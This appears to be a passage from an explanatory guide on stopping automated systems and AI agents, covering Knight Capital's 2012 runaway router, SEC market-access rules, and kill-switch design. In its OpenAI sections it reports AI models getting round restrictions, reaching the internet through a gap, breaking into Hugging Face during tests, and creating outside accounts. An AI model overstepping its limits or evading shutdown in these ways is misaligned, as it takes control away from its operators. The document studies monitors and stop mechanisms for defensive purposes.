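An agent may also have started other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a coordinating agent pass its shutdown signal to the agents below it, and that each of those agents have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises giving each agent workload its own identity so that an operator can revoke its access. Revoking a password that several agents share stops all of them.

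### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of a system with no automatic stop comes from automated trading. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of the trading volume in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

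1. In the preceding days, Knight installed new code on its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
2. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.
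3. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. The eighth server then began sending orders for shares that customers had already received, and had no counter to make it stop.
5. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.
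6. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes had passed. From 212 customer orders, the router had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Stopping the orders didn't undo the trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion short, meaning it didn't own the shares. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

The router had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could block orders. Positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit could have acted within about a second.

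Knight depended on people watching a screen. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. Yet Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, which acted when losses passed a limit.

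Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after its first trade, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### What the market access rule requires

Knight broke the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had already adopted in November 2010. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

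The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on total credit or capital;
- orders outside set limits on price or size, whether the broker checks them one by one or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

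The broker must keep direct control of these financial checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The total limit is close to an automatic stop, because once the broker reaches it, the check rejects every order that would increase the total.

SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker can't comply by sending an excessive order and then trying to cancel it, because the order might trade first. The rule doesn't set the dollar limits; brokers choose their own and should be able to justify them.

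The rule doesn't cover futures contracts, or brokers that reach the market only through another broker. Staff expect brokers to consider all their business when they set a limit, but only orders for securities on exchanges and alternative trading systems have to count towards it, so a broker could stay within its limit while building up a large position in swaps. The text also doesn't prescribe an emergency shutdown or a restart procedure. In Knight's case, the SEC reasoned that the general duty to manage the risks of market access required guidance on disconnecting.

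This rule doesn't apply to shops, but a shop's refund agent needs the same three checks: a limit on each refund, a limit on total refunds, and a test for paying the same claim twice.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

Operators of AI agents have published much less detail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that worked on tasks for long periods, after the model got round restrictions to finish its work. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false.

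Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out first, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since the restart.

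In another case, in September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, although it was expected to. OpenAI said this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, a delay Stan (2026) also reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

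OpenAI had described a rule for cases like this in its account of safeguards for its most capable models. Teams were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If the rule covered this run, the team took about five times that long. Such a time limit works better if software enforces it by stopping the run unless someone intervenes.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded faster in July. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation of an OpenAI model. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. The model had already created accounts on outside services by then, so that hour is not the full duration of the unwanted activity.

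### A stop that works without the agent's cooperation

If an agent has to shut itself down, whatever made it misbehave may also prevent it from stopping. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One of the lessons OpenAI listed afterwards was that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that the company has since introduced for stopping research work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that every job needs an identifier. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission. Once a job has been stopped, the model produces no more output for it, even if the job's own program fails to stop.

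The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them each time. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but at Knight's average rate it would have allowed about 52,000 more trades. An operator that moves money therefore still needs a check before each action.

Control Room also leaves the job's program running, so a script the model has already started could continue to act. Gulf News cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access as well as cut the link between an agent and its model.

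Control Room is meant to block model output if it fails, like a policy engine that fails closed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

An operator can know that a stop works only by trying it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which the operator stops a team of agents and confirms that none can still reach its systems. The shop could do this with a test payment account. It would count a rejected payment as a pass, but not an agent's reply that it has stopped.

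### Clearing the fault before restarting

A stop should hold until someone clears it, because stopping an agent doesn't repair it. If the shop's agent pays $1,000 in wrong refunds before each stop and restarts automatically every hour, the shop could lose up to $24,000 a day even though every stop works as intended.

Before restarting, the shop should find the cause and determine the status of every payment that was in progress. It should also test the repair outside the live system, since Knight's attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers. *Distributional AGI Safety* likewise says full operation should wait until someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

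An agent should have less freedom just after a restart, when the risk is higher than in normal work. OpenAI restored only limited access to its long-running model. After the September incident, the company paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. The shop could have a person approve every refund at first, then only those above $20, and return to the $100 limit after a few days without errors.

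How long to keep the extra supervision depends on how much it costs. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) treats this as a mathematical problem in which a supervisor chooses how much effort to put into checking and how readily to hand control back and forth. Someone also needs the authority to decide, and at the shop this shouldn't be only the manager whose targets suffer while the agent is off.

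### When the stop itself does harm

Suppose the shop's 400 daily refunds come in evenly over ten hours, and each delayed refund costs $2 in complaints. Stopping the agent then costs about $80 an hour. A fault that makes the agent wrongly pay $95 on every claim costs $3,800 an hour. On these figures, stopping for an hour is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 2%.

An agent that orders patients' repeat medicines can injure someone with a wrong order, but if the whole system stops, a patient may run out of insulin. Its operator therefore needs staff who can take over urgent orders immediately, and a way to suspend one faulty function while the others continue. The same applies to an agent that pays wages or benefits, since a person waiting for the money may miss a rent payment.

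Monitoring costs money even when it never stops a system. OpenAI estimated that monitoring the use of its models took about 20% as much computing power as the use itself. The company says in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that it "incurred great cost" strengthening its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack.

Frequent false stops weaken the control. If the shop's volume limit trips three times a week on busy mornings and a real fault occurs once a year, the manager clears about 156 false alarms for each real one. The manager may start clearing them without looking, or raise the limit. In ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the security company Check Point warns that users may try to get round controls that interrupt work too readily. It prefers to block the dangerous action and offer the agent a safe alternative, stopping the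 agent completely only as a last resort. In its own tests, this prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without any security. Check Point sells security products, so its results need independent confirmation.

There is little public evidence on how often systems are stopped by mistake. OpenAI says it made the first version of its sequence monitor deliberately conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt less, but doesn't say how often the monitor was wrong. CIOL notes that the company hasn't published false-alarm figures for Control Room either.

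Raising a limit is sometimes right. SEC staff allow brokers to change a threshold after it has blocked orders, if they follow their supervisory procedures and record the reasons. When a calculation exceeded its two-hour limit, the chemistry agent's operator considered the trade-off and kept the limit. For the shop, raising the volume limit from 100 refunds in ten minutes to 300 might end the false alarms on busy mornings. But a fault that rapidly issues $95 refunds could then cost $28,500 before the stop, instead of $9,500. The shop could instead allow 300 only during a recall.
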